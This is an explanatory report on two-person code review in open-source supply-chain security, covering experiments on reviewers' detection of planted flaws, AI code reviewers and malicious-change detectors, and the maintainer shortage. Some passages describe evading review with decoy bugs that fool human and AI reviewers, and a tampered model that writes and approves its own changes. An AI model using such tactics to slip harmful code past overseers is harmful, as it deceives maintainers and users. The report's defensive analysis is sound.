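| Are the approvers different people? | Speak to each one and compare their accounts with the list | One person controls two accounts that count, or a robot nobody listed |
| Does every change need two approvals? | Propose a harmless change from an outside account and try to merge it with one | The merge succeeds |
| Do approvals cover the final version? | Add a harmless line after approval | The old approvals still count |
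| Who can bypass the rules? | Read the bypass list and any classic branch protection settings | The list includes a person or robot without a current reason |
| Who can change the rules? | List the administrators, then compare the log of settings changes with the messages sent to maintainers | A rule was off for a time and nobody can explain why |
| Does a release need a second person? | Start a release and try to approve it yourself, then start one from another branch | Either job goes ahead |
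| Who can publish on npm? | List the maintainers, tokens and trusted processes, of which a package can have up to ten | The project finds a route it had forgotten |
| Did every release follow the rules? | Match each version on npm to an approved job on GitHub | A version has no approval or no provenance |
| Does the package match the source? | Rebuild the latest release from the public source | The maintainers cannot explain a difference |
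| Can one person stop a bad release? | Hold a drill with the most senior maintainers absent | Nobody present knows how, or has the access |

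## What code reviewers catch, and whether AI can be the second reviewer

A required approval stops a harmful change only if the reviewer notices something wrong and refuses. To find out how often reviewers notice, researchers have planted security flaws in code and asked developers to review it.

### Experiments with planted flaws

Two large experiments date from 2021 and 2022, before most developers worked with AI. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 146 developers reviewed a change that failed to check what users typed in. For 80 of them, the mistake allowed SQL injection, a famous attack in which someone types database commands into a form. The other 66 saw the same kind of mistake, but it was not linked to a famous attack they might recognise. The researchers did not tell the developers that the study was about security. After the review, they told everyone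 who had missed the flaw that the code contained one, and let them look again.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 developers 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two flaws. It wrote users' passwords into an error log, and it scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. The researchers asked 33 of the developers simply to review the code and told the rest to look for security problems.

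| Planted flaw | Found without a prompt | Found with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 65% | 81%, counting both looks |
| Unchecked input with no famous attack (2021) | 21% | 32%, counting both looks |
| Password scrambling with MD5 (2022) | 21% | 61% |
| Passwords in an error log (2022) | 3% | 46% |

Some of the prompted developers in 2022 also had a checklist, either a general one with 22 questions or a short one with the seven that applied to the code. Neither checklist made a significant difference.

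These figures suggest that telling reviewers what to look for can matter more than adding reviewers. If unprompted reviewers worked independently, it would take four of them to match one prompted reviewer on the MD5 flaw and about twenty on the error log flaw. The second estimate depends on the one unprompted developer who found the flaw, and that developer worked at a bank that warns its staff about exactly that mistake. Adding a prompt to a project's review instructions takes almost no effort, but neither experiment tested whether people still respond to the same prompt after seeing it on hundreds of changes.

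Many unprompted reviewers said they had been thinking about other things, such as whether the code was readable. One who missed the MD5 flaw wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." This is close to social loafing, except that the other check did not exist. In the 2021 experiment, eight people missed the less famous flaw because they mistook an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability. A dishonest author could exploit this by leaving a small, obvious bug for the reviewer to find.

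The volunteers were reviewing unfamiliar code for a project that did not exist, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But 357 of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment never finished it, and those who finished may have been unusually diligent. The choice of flaws matters more, because the researchers picked well-known mistakes and an insider can pick something obscure. The lower detection rates are therefore probably the better guide to sabotage.

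Newer studies of developers writing code with AI assistants give little reason to think that reviewers have become more alert. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed programming tasks with and without GitHub Copilot, knowing that the researchers would judge security. None produced a fully secure solution, and many did not realise it. For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), researchers interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them work with AI assistants. The assistants produced plausible code with protections missing unless someone explicitly asked for security. The study also found that developers were starting to leave security until the review instead of considering it while writing, as they once had. If that is common, reviewers are taking on work that authors used to do.

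### Why one change rarely reveals intent

A reviewer who finds a flaw may still be unable to tell whether the author put it there on purpose. The Secure Software Supply Chain Center, a research group funded by the US National Science Foundation, discussed this problem with practitioners at three closed meetings in 2025. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) summarises the views of 18 people from industry, *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) those of 12 people from US government agencies, and *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) those of another ten from industry. The speakers are anonymous, and their remarks are professional opinions rather than measurements.

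Participants at all three meetings found it hard to distinguish malice from error. At the government meeting, one participant suggested that the most effective way to write a malicious change is to copy an example from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of programming mistakes. If caught, the author could claim to have made the same mistake as thousands of honest programmers.

In March, one participant proposed looking at a contributor's whole history, since a single change shows only one moment. By September the suggestions were more specific. Reviewers could watch for unusual working hours, edits to unexpected files or a sudden change of signing key. They could also ask whether a change gives the program a new ability, such as opening network connections.

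A contributor's history is most useful when someone has stolen an account, because the thief may behave differently from the owner. It would have misled reviewers in the xz case, where Jia Tan's eight malicious changes followed years of useful work. Looking for new abilities in the code is more promising against a dishonest maintainer, because that check doesn't depend on who wrote it. But the xz attacker hid part of the attack in the scripts that build the program, which is "where everyone has blind spots", as one participant said in March.

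A reviewer can refuse a change without proving bad intent or accusing anyone of it. A participant in the government meeting pointed out that people may struggle to work out what disguised code does but can still recognise that it is disguised. A project could therefore tell reviewers to reject anything whose purpose the author cannot explain, including test files of unknown origin, although this would slow down some honest contributors.

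A required review gives at least one person other than the author a reason to open the file. Open-source developers often say that public code is safe because so many people can read it, but Hamer and colleagues report one participant's reply that nobody is really looking.

A project that tests its reviewers with suspicious changes needs their consent, which they can give in advance without knowing when a test will come. In 2020 researchers from the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, without asking its maintainers. The maintainers objected to being experimented on, and in April 2021 they barred the university from contributing. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

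### Is imperfect review worth requiring?

Suppose a reviewer catches 21 per cent of harmful changes, the rate at which unprompted developers caught two of the planted flaws. An attacker who needs only one change would succeed 79 per cent of the time. If each review were independent, an attack that needs eight changes, like the one on xz, would have an 85 per cent chance of at least one being caught. If the reviewer catches only 3 per cent of harmful changes, that chance falls to 22 per cent.

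Those figures are optimistic, because a reviewer who trusts the author, or knows little about build scripts, is likely to miss all eight for the same reason. Catching one also achieves little if the reviewer only fixes it. After finding a serious flaw, a project should recheck the author's other recent changes, even if nobody suspects malice.

Review might also deter insiders from planting flaws. The experiments could not measure this, because nobody's reputation depended on the planted code. Deterrence is probably weaker when a flaw looks like an innocent mistake, since the insider then risks only some embarrassment.

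Git records who changed what even without review, but review also records who approved the change and any questions they asked. After an attack, this can help investigators decide what else to check, though that benefit is small compared with preventing the attack.

Supporters of two-party review also argue that it forces an insider to recruit an accomplice. It does so only if an honest reviewer would catch the change. An insider with a 79 per cent chance of fooling an honest colleague has little reason to risk asking for help, and creating a second account under a false name may be easier than either. The argument becomes stronger as reviewers get better at catching bad changes and as the project verifies their identities.

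The strongest reason to require review is that it protects against stolen accounts, as in the keyv attack, because the thief has to wait for a colleague to approve the change even when nobody is paying attention. Review offers much less protection against a patient maintainer who knows what reviewers overlook, so a project should not treat an approval as proof that the code is safe.

### What AI reviewers find

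An AI reviewer can read every change within minutes and does not get tired, but early results were discouraging. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (2025) tested GitHub's AI reviewer on code with known flaws and found that it often missed serious ones, including SQL injection. Tools tested in 2026 were more capable, but the results depend heavily on what the researchers counted as a success.

*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether AI reviewers objected to the right thing. CodeRabbit, a popular commercial reviewer, blocked 24 of 31 pull requests that contained a security flaw, but it correctly described the flaw in only 16 and objected to something else in the other eight. One change let people reach data belonging to another project, and an AI reviewer blocked it over an unrelated concern about how a web page displayed secrets. The author could have fixed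 that and resubmitted the change with the real flaw intact. A decoy bug might therefore fool an AI reviewer much as it could fool a human one.

CodeRabbit described 16 of the 31 flaws, or about half, which is close to what prompted developers achieved in 2022, though the flaws were different. It described none of the seven flaws that required reading files the change had not touched, and only three of the 14 in which something was missing, such as a check that users own the data they ask for.

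The researchers' tool, PRGuard, gathers related code from the rest of the project, proposes possible flaws and then tests each one against that code. It blocked slightly fewer pull requests than CodeRabbit but described 22 of the 31 flaws. The comparison may favour PRGuard, because an earlier run with a different AI model had first discovered 12 of those flaws. PRGuard also blocked four of 50 safe changes, a rate that would irritate developers on a busy project.

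Most of these flaws probably began as honest mistakes. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, built an AI reviewer to look for deliberate harm. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues report in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* that it achieved a "balanced accuracy" above 93.5 per cent. This is the average of the share of harmful changes the tool catches and the share of safe ones it clears. The second share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the tool must have caught at least 87 per cent of the harmful changes in the test.

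The tool's false alarm rate fell from more than 10 per cent in early versions to 0.03 per cent. Datadog handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, so the lower rate means about three false alarms a week instead of about a thousand, few enough for security engineers to investigate. The tool sends its alerts to those engineers and does not approve changes itself.

A later version, described by Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues in *From single pull requests to full software packages*, addresses the problem of intent by looking beyond the change. A cheap AI model screens everything, and a stronger one investigates whatever looks suspicious. The stronger model can check, for example, the author's history or whether someone added a harmful step and then quietly removed it. In a test on 690 changes, adding the stronger model cut false alarms from 17 to none. The reported accuracy of 99.86 per cent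 implies one remaining error, which must have been a missed attack. In one real attack, the investigation found that the author's account was seven days old and had no followers, though Jia Tan's account would have looked much less suspicious.

Datadog also scans new releases on npm and PyPI. In May 2026 it detected a harmful version of the node-ipc package within five minutes, and told its customers less than 50 minutes later. Scanners like this make waiting periods more useful.

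*MALTOTAL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that picks out risky operations, such as running commands or sending data, and asks an AI model to judge the surrounding code. Between 93 and 99 per cent of its alarms were correct, depending on the programming language. But about half of the Python packages in the test were malicious, a far higher share than normal. The published figures imply that the tool wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the harmless Python packages. If one package in a thousand were malicious, it would raise about 44 false alarms for every real attack.

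Not every automatic reviewer uses AI. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes Lily, a tool that relies on fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. Lily compares the old and new versions of a program for ten minutes and raises an alarm if an input makes the new one do something unusual that the old one did not. For example, a backdoor in the file-transfer program vsFTPd gave full control of the computer to anyone who logged in with the user name ":)". Because Lily checks what the program does, it may catch harm that a human or an AI model overlooks when reading the code, but it can only find a backdoor that one of its inputs happens to trigger.

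| Tool | Harmful cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | Blocked 24 of 31 changes, described 16 of the flaws | None in 6 safe changes |
| PRGuard, using the DeepSeek model | Blocked 22 of 31 changes, described 22 of the flaws | 4 in 50 safe changes |
| Datadog's reviewer of changes, first version | At least 87% | 0.03% |
| Datadog's package scanner | 95.5% of confirmed malicious packages | "Low", with no figure |
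| MalTotal | 88–97%, depending on the language | About 4% of harmless Python packages |
| Lily | 90% on average, but with only 13 harmful changes | 0.2% on average, with 432 safe changes |

The tests differ too much to rank the tools. Whole packages written to steal passwords are probably easier to recognise than one harmful line in a legitimate project. Datadog also tested its own product on its own collection of attacks.

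These results justify using an AI reviewer as an extra check, but the order of the checks matters. A human who reads "no problems found" before opening the code is primed, like a nurse who hears the expected dose before reading the label. Cymek's image experiments suggest that marking possible problems does less damage. A project could start the AI review after the first human has finished, or show the AI's warnings immediately and withhold any all-clear.

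### When the same model writes and reviews

An AI model learns to program from existing code. If a mistake is common in that code, the model may make it when writing code and miss it when reviewing code. This is a common-mode failure, because the same gap in training causes both the mistake and the failure to catch it.

*Broken by Default* (2026) tested this with 89 pieces of AI-written code that a mathematical tool had proved to be vulnerable. The researchers asked the model that had written each piece to review it for security. The models identified 70 as vulnerable and missed 19, or 21 per cent. As with the developers in 2022, a request to look for security problems made a large difference. A model can evidently identify a pattern as dangerous during a review and still produce it when nobody asks about security.

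How a project should respond to the 19 misses depends on their cause. If they were random, a second review by the same model would cut the share of flaws missed from 21 per cent to about 5 per cent. If they came from a gap in training, the model would miss the same flaws however many times it reviewed the code. The misses were probably a mix of the two. Two nurses likewise tend to miss the same difficult errors.

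Using a different company's model as the second reviewer should help, but less than a fully independent reviewer would, because many models' training data includes much of the same public code. The second reviewer also has to be competent, and a different kind of tool is not necessarily better. In *Broken by Default*, CodeQL, which searches code for known patterns of error, found none of the flaws.

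Using the same model to write and review a change also creates a security risk. Anyone who tampered with the model could influence both the change and its review, much like a person who controls two maintainers' accounts.

### When AI writes the change

AI already writes much of the code that people review. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*). The share is probably lower elsewhere. In a survey by Sonar, which makes code-checking tools, professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 per cent of the code they contributed in 2025.

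Google's figure shows that a person still approves the code, but it doesn't measure how closely that person reads it. At the September summit, participants worried about teams that ship AI-written code quickly without fully understanding it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that review became a bottleneck at companies that adopted AI agents, and that pressure adds to reviewers' temptation to skim.

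Current rules hold humans responsible for AI-written code. The Linux kernel's guidance on AI coding assistants forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, which contributors use to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The person who submits an AI-written change must review it, sign it and take full responsibility for it. This doesn't provide a second opinion, because the person who signs is also the one who asked for the code.

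SLSA counts only humans as trusted persons, so an AI agent cannot give one of the two approvals. The standard also has an exemption for trusted robots, but no single person may control such a robot, and a coding agent is a poor candidate. One user cannot rewrite the underlying model, but whoever writes the instructions largely decides what the agent produces. It is therefore safer to treat that user as the author. If only that user has approved the agent's change, it has had no independent review, regardless of the names on the pull request.

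In October 2026, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it in the middle of a task, according to The Next Web. Some controls on human insiders, such as withholding approval, also work on AI agents, but the threat of dismissal or prison does not.

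Being able to stop an agent is useful only if somebody notices in time that it has gone wrong. An agent may make dozens of changes while a person reads one, so a project should not rely on someone watching it work. If every change has to wait until a human approves it, reviewers can take as much time as they need.

Tidetable's five maintainers could apply these rules with few new tools or procedures. If Asha asks an agent to speed up the tide calculations, she counts as the author, and two of the others must approve the change. These reviewers are told to look for security problems and to reject anything Asha cannot explain. A model from a different company also reviews the change, and a human must answer each of its warnings before the merge. Even if the model finds nothing, the change still needs both human approvals.

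## Which projects can staff a second reviewer

Tidetable can divide its powers because it has five maintainers, but most projects have too few. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2025) reports that one participant at an industry meeting suggested multi-party review as a defence against malicious changes. The paper adds that this doesn't work for most open-source packages, because they have only one or two active maintainers.

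### How many maintainers there are

In a catalogue of 11.8 million open-source projects, the blog Open Source Security (2025) found that about 7 million had one maintainer and another 4 million had an unknown number. Even among the 13,000 npm packages with more than a million downloads a month, about half had a single maintainer. *State of npm Supply Chain Trust* (2026), published by getcommit.dev, a site that scores packages for risk, found in April 2026 that 15 of the 50 most downloaded npm packages had a single maintainer. Those 15 accounted for 34 per cent of the group's downloads.

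Registry counts are only a rough guide to who could review code, because a package may have reviewers on GitHub whom the registry doesn't list, and some listed maintainers may have left years ago. Some packages have nobody who could review code. *weekend at bernies* (2026) lists tiny npm packages, such as fast-deep-equal, that three to five million code repositories depend on and that no maintainer has touched in years.

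Survey results are similar. Almost three quarters of surveyed projects have three maintainers or fewer, according to FOSS Force's *Open source powers the world, but who should keep it running* (2025). Three is just enough for a rule that any two must agree. If each were absent 20 per cent of the time, as in the earlier illustration, the project would be unable to publish about 10 per cent of the time.

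Many maintainers are also unpaid. *What open source maintainers shared with us* (Swillus, 2024) reports on a German public fund's survey of 536 maintainers. A third were unpaid but wanted pay, about 30 per cent earned too little from the work to live on, and 31 per cent worked alone. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers, 44 per cent were unpaid and wanted pay, while another 16 per cent were unpaid and not asking for it (Cybersecurity Dive). OpenUK's *Open Source Skills Report 2026* (2026) also puts the unpaid share at around 60 per cent. The surveys reached different people, so the exact share is uncertain. A funding scheme may not persuade the 16 per cent who were not asking for pay to take on more work.

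### How many projects already review every change

OpenSSF Scorecard automatically rates a project's security practices from 0 to 10. *Assumptions to Evidence* (2025) analysed its results for 146,951 npm packages. It found that 74.6 per cent scored zero for code review and 85.9 per cent scored zero for branch protection, the settings that can enforce a review. Hegewald and Beyer (2025), in *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software*, examined 3,248 scientific projects, most of which had passed peer review at a software journal. Even so, 62.9 per cent scored zero for code review, 3.8 per cent had full marks, and only 15.1 per cent required an approval before a merge.

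A project that reviews some of its changes can still score zero, because two unreviewed changes by humans are enough under the scoring that Hegewald and Beyer describe. This strict rule suits the purpose here, since an insider needs only one change that nobody else reads. Even Allstar, one of OpenSSF's own security tools, scored zero in September 2026, because OpenSSF Scorecard (2026) found no approvals among the five changes it sampled.

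*Assumptions to Evidence* also found that packages with more contributors were more likely to practise review, with a correlation of 0.61. This supports the summit's remark that small projects struggle to do it.

### What a second reader costs

Suppose one maintainer already approves every change to a project, and a second person is now added to read each one. If a review takes 30 minutes, this adds that much work for each accepted change. The table applies this calculation to three invented projects.

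| | Company team | Foundation-backed project | Lone volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Hours each person gives per week | 40 | 8 | 5 |
| Changes accepted per week | 40 | 15 | 3 |
| Extra review per week | 20 hours | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Extra review as a share of the project's time | 5% | 19% | 30% |
| Average wait for a reviewer in an emergency | 15 minutes | 4.8 hours | 3.5 days |

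The waiting times depend on further assumptions. The company has a colleague on call who answers within about 15 minutes. In the foundation's project, the author's four colleagues each check their messages once a day at random times, so the first of them sees the request after 4.8 hours on average. The volunteer has found a friend who checks messages once a week.

The company can plan for the rule as a modest expense. The foundation's project would give up almost a fifth of its time, and more if it used GitHub's setting for two approvals. With that setting, if maintainers wrote ten of the 15 changes, each of those ten would need another reader, and the total would rise to 12.5 hours, or 31 per cent of the project's time.

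The lone volunteer can't supply the missing hour and a half, because it has to come from somebody else. Even with a recruit, the project could not use the two-approval setting, since only one person besides the author could approve a change. The two would have to require one approval and agree that both will read any change from an outsider.

Most fixes can wait 4.8 hours, but 3.5 days is too long if attackers are already using a flaw. As with urgent aircraft repairs in Europe, a small project could let one person act alone in an emergency, with a review as soon as a colleague is free. A thief could also claim an emergency, so every use of the exception should alert someone else.

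### What AI-written contributions have added

Anyone can now produce a plausible change in minutes, but a maintainer still has to read it. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared activity in 294 popular projects in 2025 with a forecast based on the two previous years. Pull requests were 6.8 per cent above the forecast, or about 520 extra a week, which is fewer than two per project. The share of one-time contributors' pull requests that projects merged was also lower than forecast, by 18 per cent.

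The study can't show how much AI contributed to this, because it had no comparison group and other things also changed in 2025. Regular contributors, who are not the people usually blamed, submitted most of the extra pull requests. But some projects clearly suffered. The makers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their rewards for security reports in January 2026. According to Afroz and colleagues, the share of valid reports had fallen from about one in six to one in 20 or 30.

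The review load grew in 2026. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as AI "slop", meaning low-quality generated work, and found 1,786 in 76 projects. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and stayed above 320 in June and July. Two projects accounted for about 42 per cent of the total. The true number is higher, since many maintainers close such requests without labelling them.

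Projects merged only 11 of the 1,786. This limits the effect on two-person review, because one person can reject a change, so the work falls on the first reviewer. If the lone volunteer in the table spent five minutes rejecting each of ten bad submissions a week, that would take a sixth of their available time.

Maintainers rarely saw these submissions as attacks, and gave possible malice as a reason in only three cases. The submissions pose a more indirect danger, because a reviewer who has rejected ten careless changes may have little patience left for the eleventh. Afroz and colleagues quote a Reddit user who warned that some people were building realistic GitHub profiles to prepare for supply-chain attacks. Jia Tan needed more than two years of useful contributions before planting the xz backdoor, and AI could make a record like that much easier to fake.

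Maintainers are responding mainly by raising barriers to contributions. In Afroz and colleagues' survey of 229 practitioners, 73 per cent said they were likely to tighten automatic tests and 71 per cent to close suspicious submissions without a review. Only 34 per cent were likely to expand the group that sorts incoming work, by rotating the job or inviting community members to help. This was the least popular of the 11 options, although it would add reviewers most directly. Many maintainers also use AI to sort reports and spot duplicates, according to GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026). Barriers save time now, but they also turn away newcomers who might have become reviewers in a few years.

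### Ways to find a second person

Paying maintainers has the most evidence behind it, though much of that evidence comes from Tidelift, which sells the service. In its 2024 survey, 53 per cent of paid maintainers had a review process with multiple reviewers, compared with 27 per cent of unpaid ones, according to Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security*. Pay may not explain the whole difference, because larger projects are probably more likely to have both money and reviewers. Tidelift (2024) also describes paying a group of maintainers to complete specific security tasks, after which their Scorecard scores improved "dramatically". This shows that payment can get such tasks done, but the Cyber Statecraft Initiative's *O$$ Security* (2024) found no earlier large-scale study of whether it makes users safer.

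Paying a lone maintainer gives that person more time, but the project still has nobody else who can refuse a harmful change. A fund that wants two-person control has to pay for a second person as well.

Paying for outside review might cost less than one would expect. In the example, the volunteer's project needs 1.5 hours of it a week, or 75 hours over a 50-week year. At €60 an hour, that is €4,500. The same review for the roughly 6,500 single-maintainer packages among npm's most downloaded would cost about €29 million a year, and probably less, because many small packages hardly ever change. Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk* (2025) describes a proposed European fund of at least €350 million over seven years, or €50 million a year. That fund would also have to cover every other kind of maintenance and many other packages. Finding enough competent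 people who want to read someone else's code may be harder than finding the money.

Lone maintainers could instead review each other's work. If two of them had projects like the one in the table, each would spend an hour and a half a week reviewing the other's changes. There are many possible partners, since npm's four million single-person packages belong to about 900,000 people. Thieves could also target the partner's account, so it should be able to approve changes but not publish them. Two friends who trade approvals may also stop reading carefully. There is little evidence yet on how well such swaps work.

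Companies that depend on a package have the staff and a reason to help. Aeva Black told DFRLab that every manufacturer using open-source code should support the projects behind it with money, employees' time or other help. A company engineer who acts as second approver protects all the package's users, but many companies review packages only for themselves. At the September 2024 summit, one participant described a firm that inspects each package the first time a developer asks for it, then keeps an approved copy. Every other user must repeat that work unless the firm publishes its findings. Rahman and colleagues report that participants in another summit a year later wanted Google or GitHub to publish sets of packages that those companies had already checked.

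A company or project can also reduce the number of packages that need a reviewer. The Apache Airflow project, which makes a tool for scheduling data-processing jobs, worked with Alpha-Omega, an OpenSSF funding programme, to audit its dependencies and find or create alternatives to some of them. Participants in the July 2025 government summit considered this work a success, though Hamer and colleagues give no figures.

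A foundation can look for a reviewer in a neighbouring project and appoint a successor when a maintainer leaves. *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) used Scorecard to compare research software with projects at the Apache Software Foundation, and found code review and branch protection less often in research software. The foundation may explain some of the difference, but projects that join a foundation are also more likely to have several maintainers already. A library of fifty lines would gain little from a foundation's meetings and rules.

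If there are too few reviewers, they should start with the packages where harm would spread furthest. A small library can matter more than a popular package because it can reach millions of users inside other packages. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) therefore models how the effects of changes in maintenance spread from one Python package to others. According to *showing our work* (2026), the model covers 718,750 packages and two million links between them, and the researchers used it to judge how well three funding schemes choose whom to support.

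Within a project, the second person could read only the riskiest changes, such as those to build scripts, dependencies, settings and binary files. If these made up a fifth of all changes, the volunteer's project would need 18 minutes of help a week instead of 90. But an insider would then hide harmful code in a change that looks routine.

For a very small project, a check before each release is probably the best use of scarce help. The second person calls the maintainer to confirm that they meant to publish, compares the package with the public source and reads any changes to the scripts. At one release a month and an hour per check, this takes 12 hours a year, or €720 at the same rate. The phone call would have exposed the stolen account in the keyv attack, and the comparison might have revealed the extra lines in xz. The check would do little against a dishonest maintainer who hides a flaw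 in the public source.

### Who should bear the burden

Volunteers have good reason to resent being told to find a second reviewer. They gave their code away without promising anything, and companies that profit from it now want it to meet company standards. Donald Fischer, Tidelift's chief executive, said in 2023 that maintainers were being held to new standards without recognition or pay for the extra work (quoted in Help Net Security's *Unpaid open source maintainers struggle with increased security demands*). Miranda Heath, in a report on burnout quoted in *Open source maintainers need to go in with open eyes*, argues that developers who share their work freely are "vulnerable to exploitation and harm". The demands may also drive people out. OpenUK reports that 60 per cent of maintainers have considered leaving because of stress and lack of recognition.

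Users face the same danger whether or not the maintainer earns anything, but that doesn't settle who should do the work. The Wilson Center's *How to Secure Open Source Software* (2024) argues that the companies that benefit should review code, contribute improvements or employ maintainers, though it concedes that they use too much open-source software to review it all. Stewart Scott of the Atlantic Council told DFRLab that companies needn't think of this as charity, because they benefit directly when the projects they rely on are healthy.

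Pressing volunteers to add a reviewer can also weaken security. A tired maintainer told to find a second person may accept the first stranger who offers, which is how the attacker got into xz. Users who want two-person control should therefore offer a reviewer or pay for one, and accept a refusal from the maintainer.

European law broadly follows this division. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets mandatory security requirements for manufacturers of software and connected devices, as Hamer and colleagues note. A manufacturer must take due care when it builds other people's components, including free ones, into a product. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has written. Duties to report exploited flaws and serious incidents began in September 2026, and most of the other duties apply from December 2027.

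The Act creates a category with lighter duties for open-source stewards, which are organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to free software meant for commercial use. A steward must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some flaws and incidents, but it does not face fines. Volunteers who publish code outside any commercial activity have none of these duties.

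The Act does not require a second person to approve each change. It could still add reviewers if manufacturers decide that lending an engineer to the projects they use is the cheapest way to take due care. It could make matters worse if they send volunteers long questionnaires instead.

### Projects with one maintainer

A lone maintainer can't create joint control. They can still use staged publishing to guard against stolen accounts, automatic builds that outsiders can check, and an AI reviewer to catch some mistakes, but none of these measures restrains the maintainer.

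The maintainer can also prepare for illness or a lost account by letting a trusted friend withdraw a bad release but not publish a new one. It helps to say in the project's description that one person runs it, so users can decide what precautions to take. A company that depends on the project may then offer a reviewer.

Users should treat a package as unsupervised if any one person can send them new code without someone else's approval. That covers most packages, including many run by honest and skilled people. A package with several maintainers may still be unsupervised, because each of them may be able to publish alone. Users can check whether different people wrote and approved recent changes, and ask who has to approve a release. If nobody can answer, it is safer to assume that releases don't need approval.

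If a package has no second reviewer, its users have to provide their own safeguards. A company can wait before installing new versions, restrict what the program can reach on its computers, or read the changes itself. If the package is a few dozen lines long, developers can copy the code into their own product and stop taking updates, though they then have to fix any flaws themselves. A new version of a package that hasn't been updated for years is especially suspicious, because somebody may have taken over the maintainer's account.
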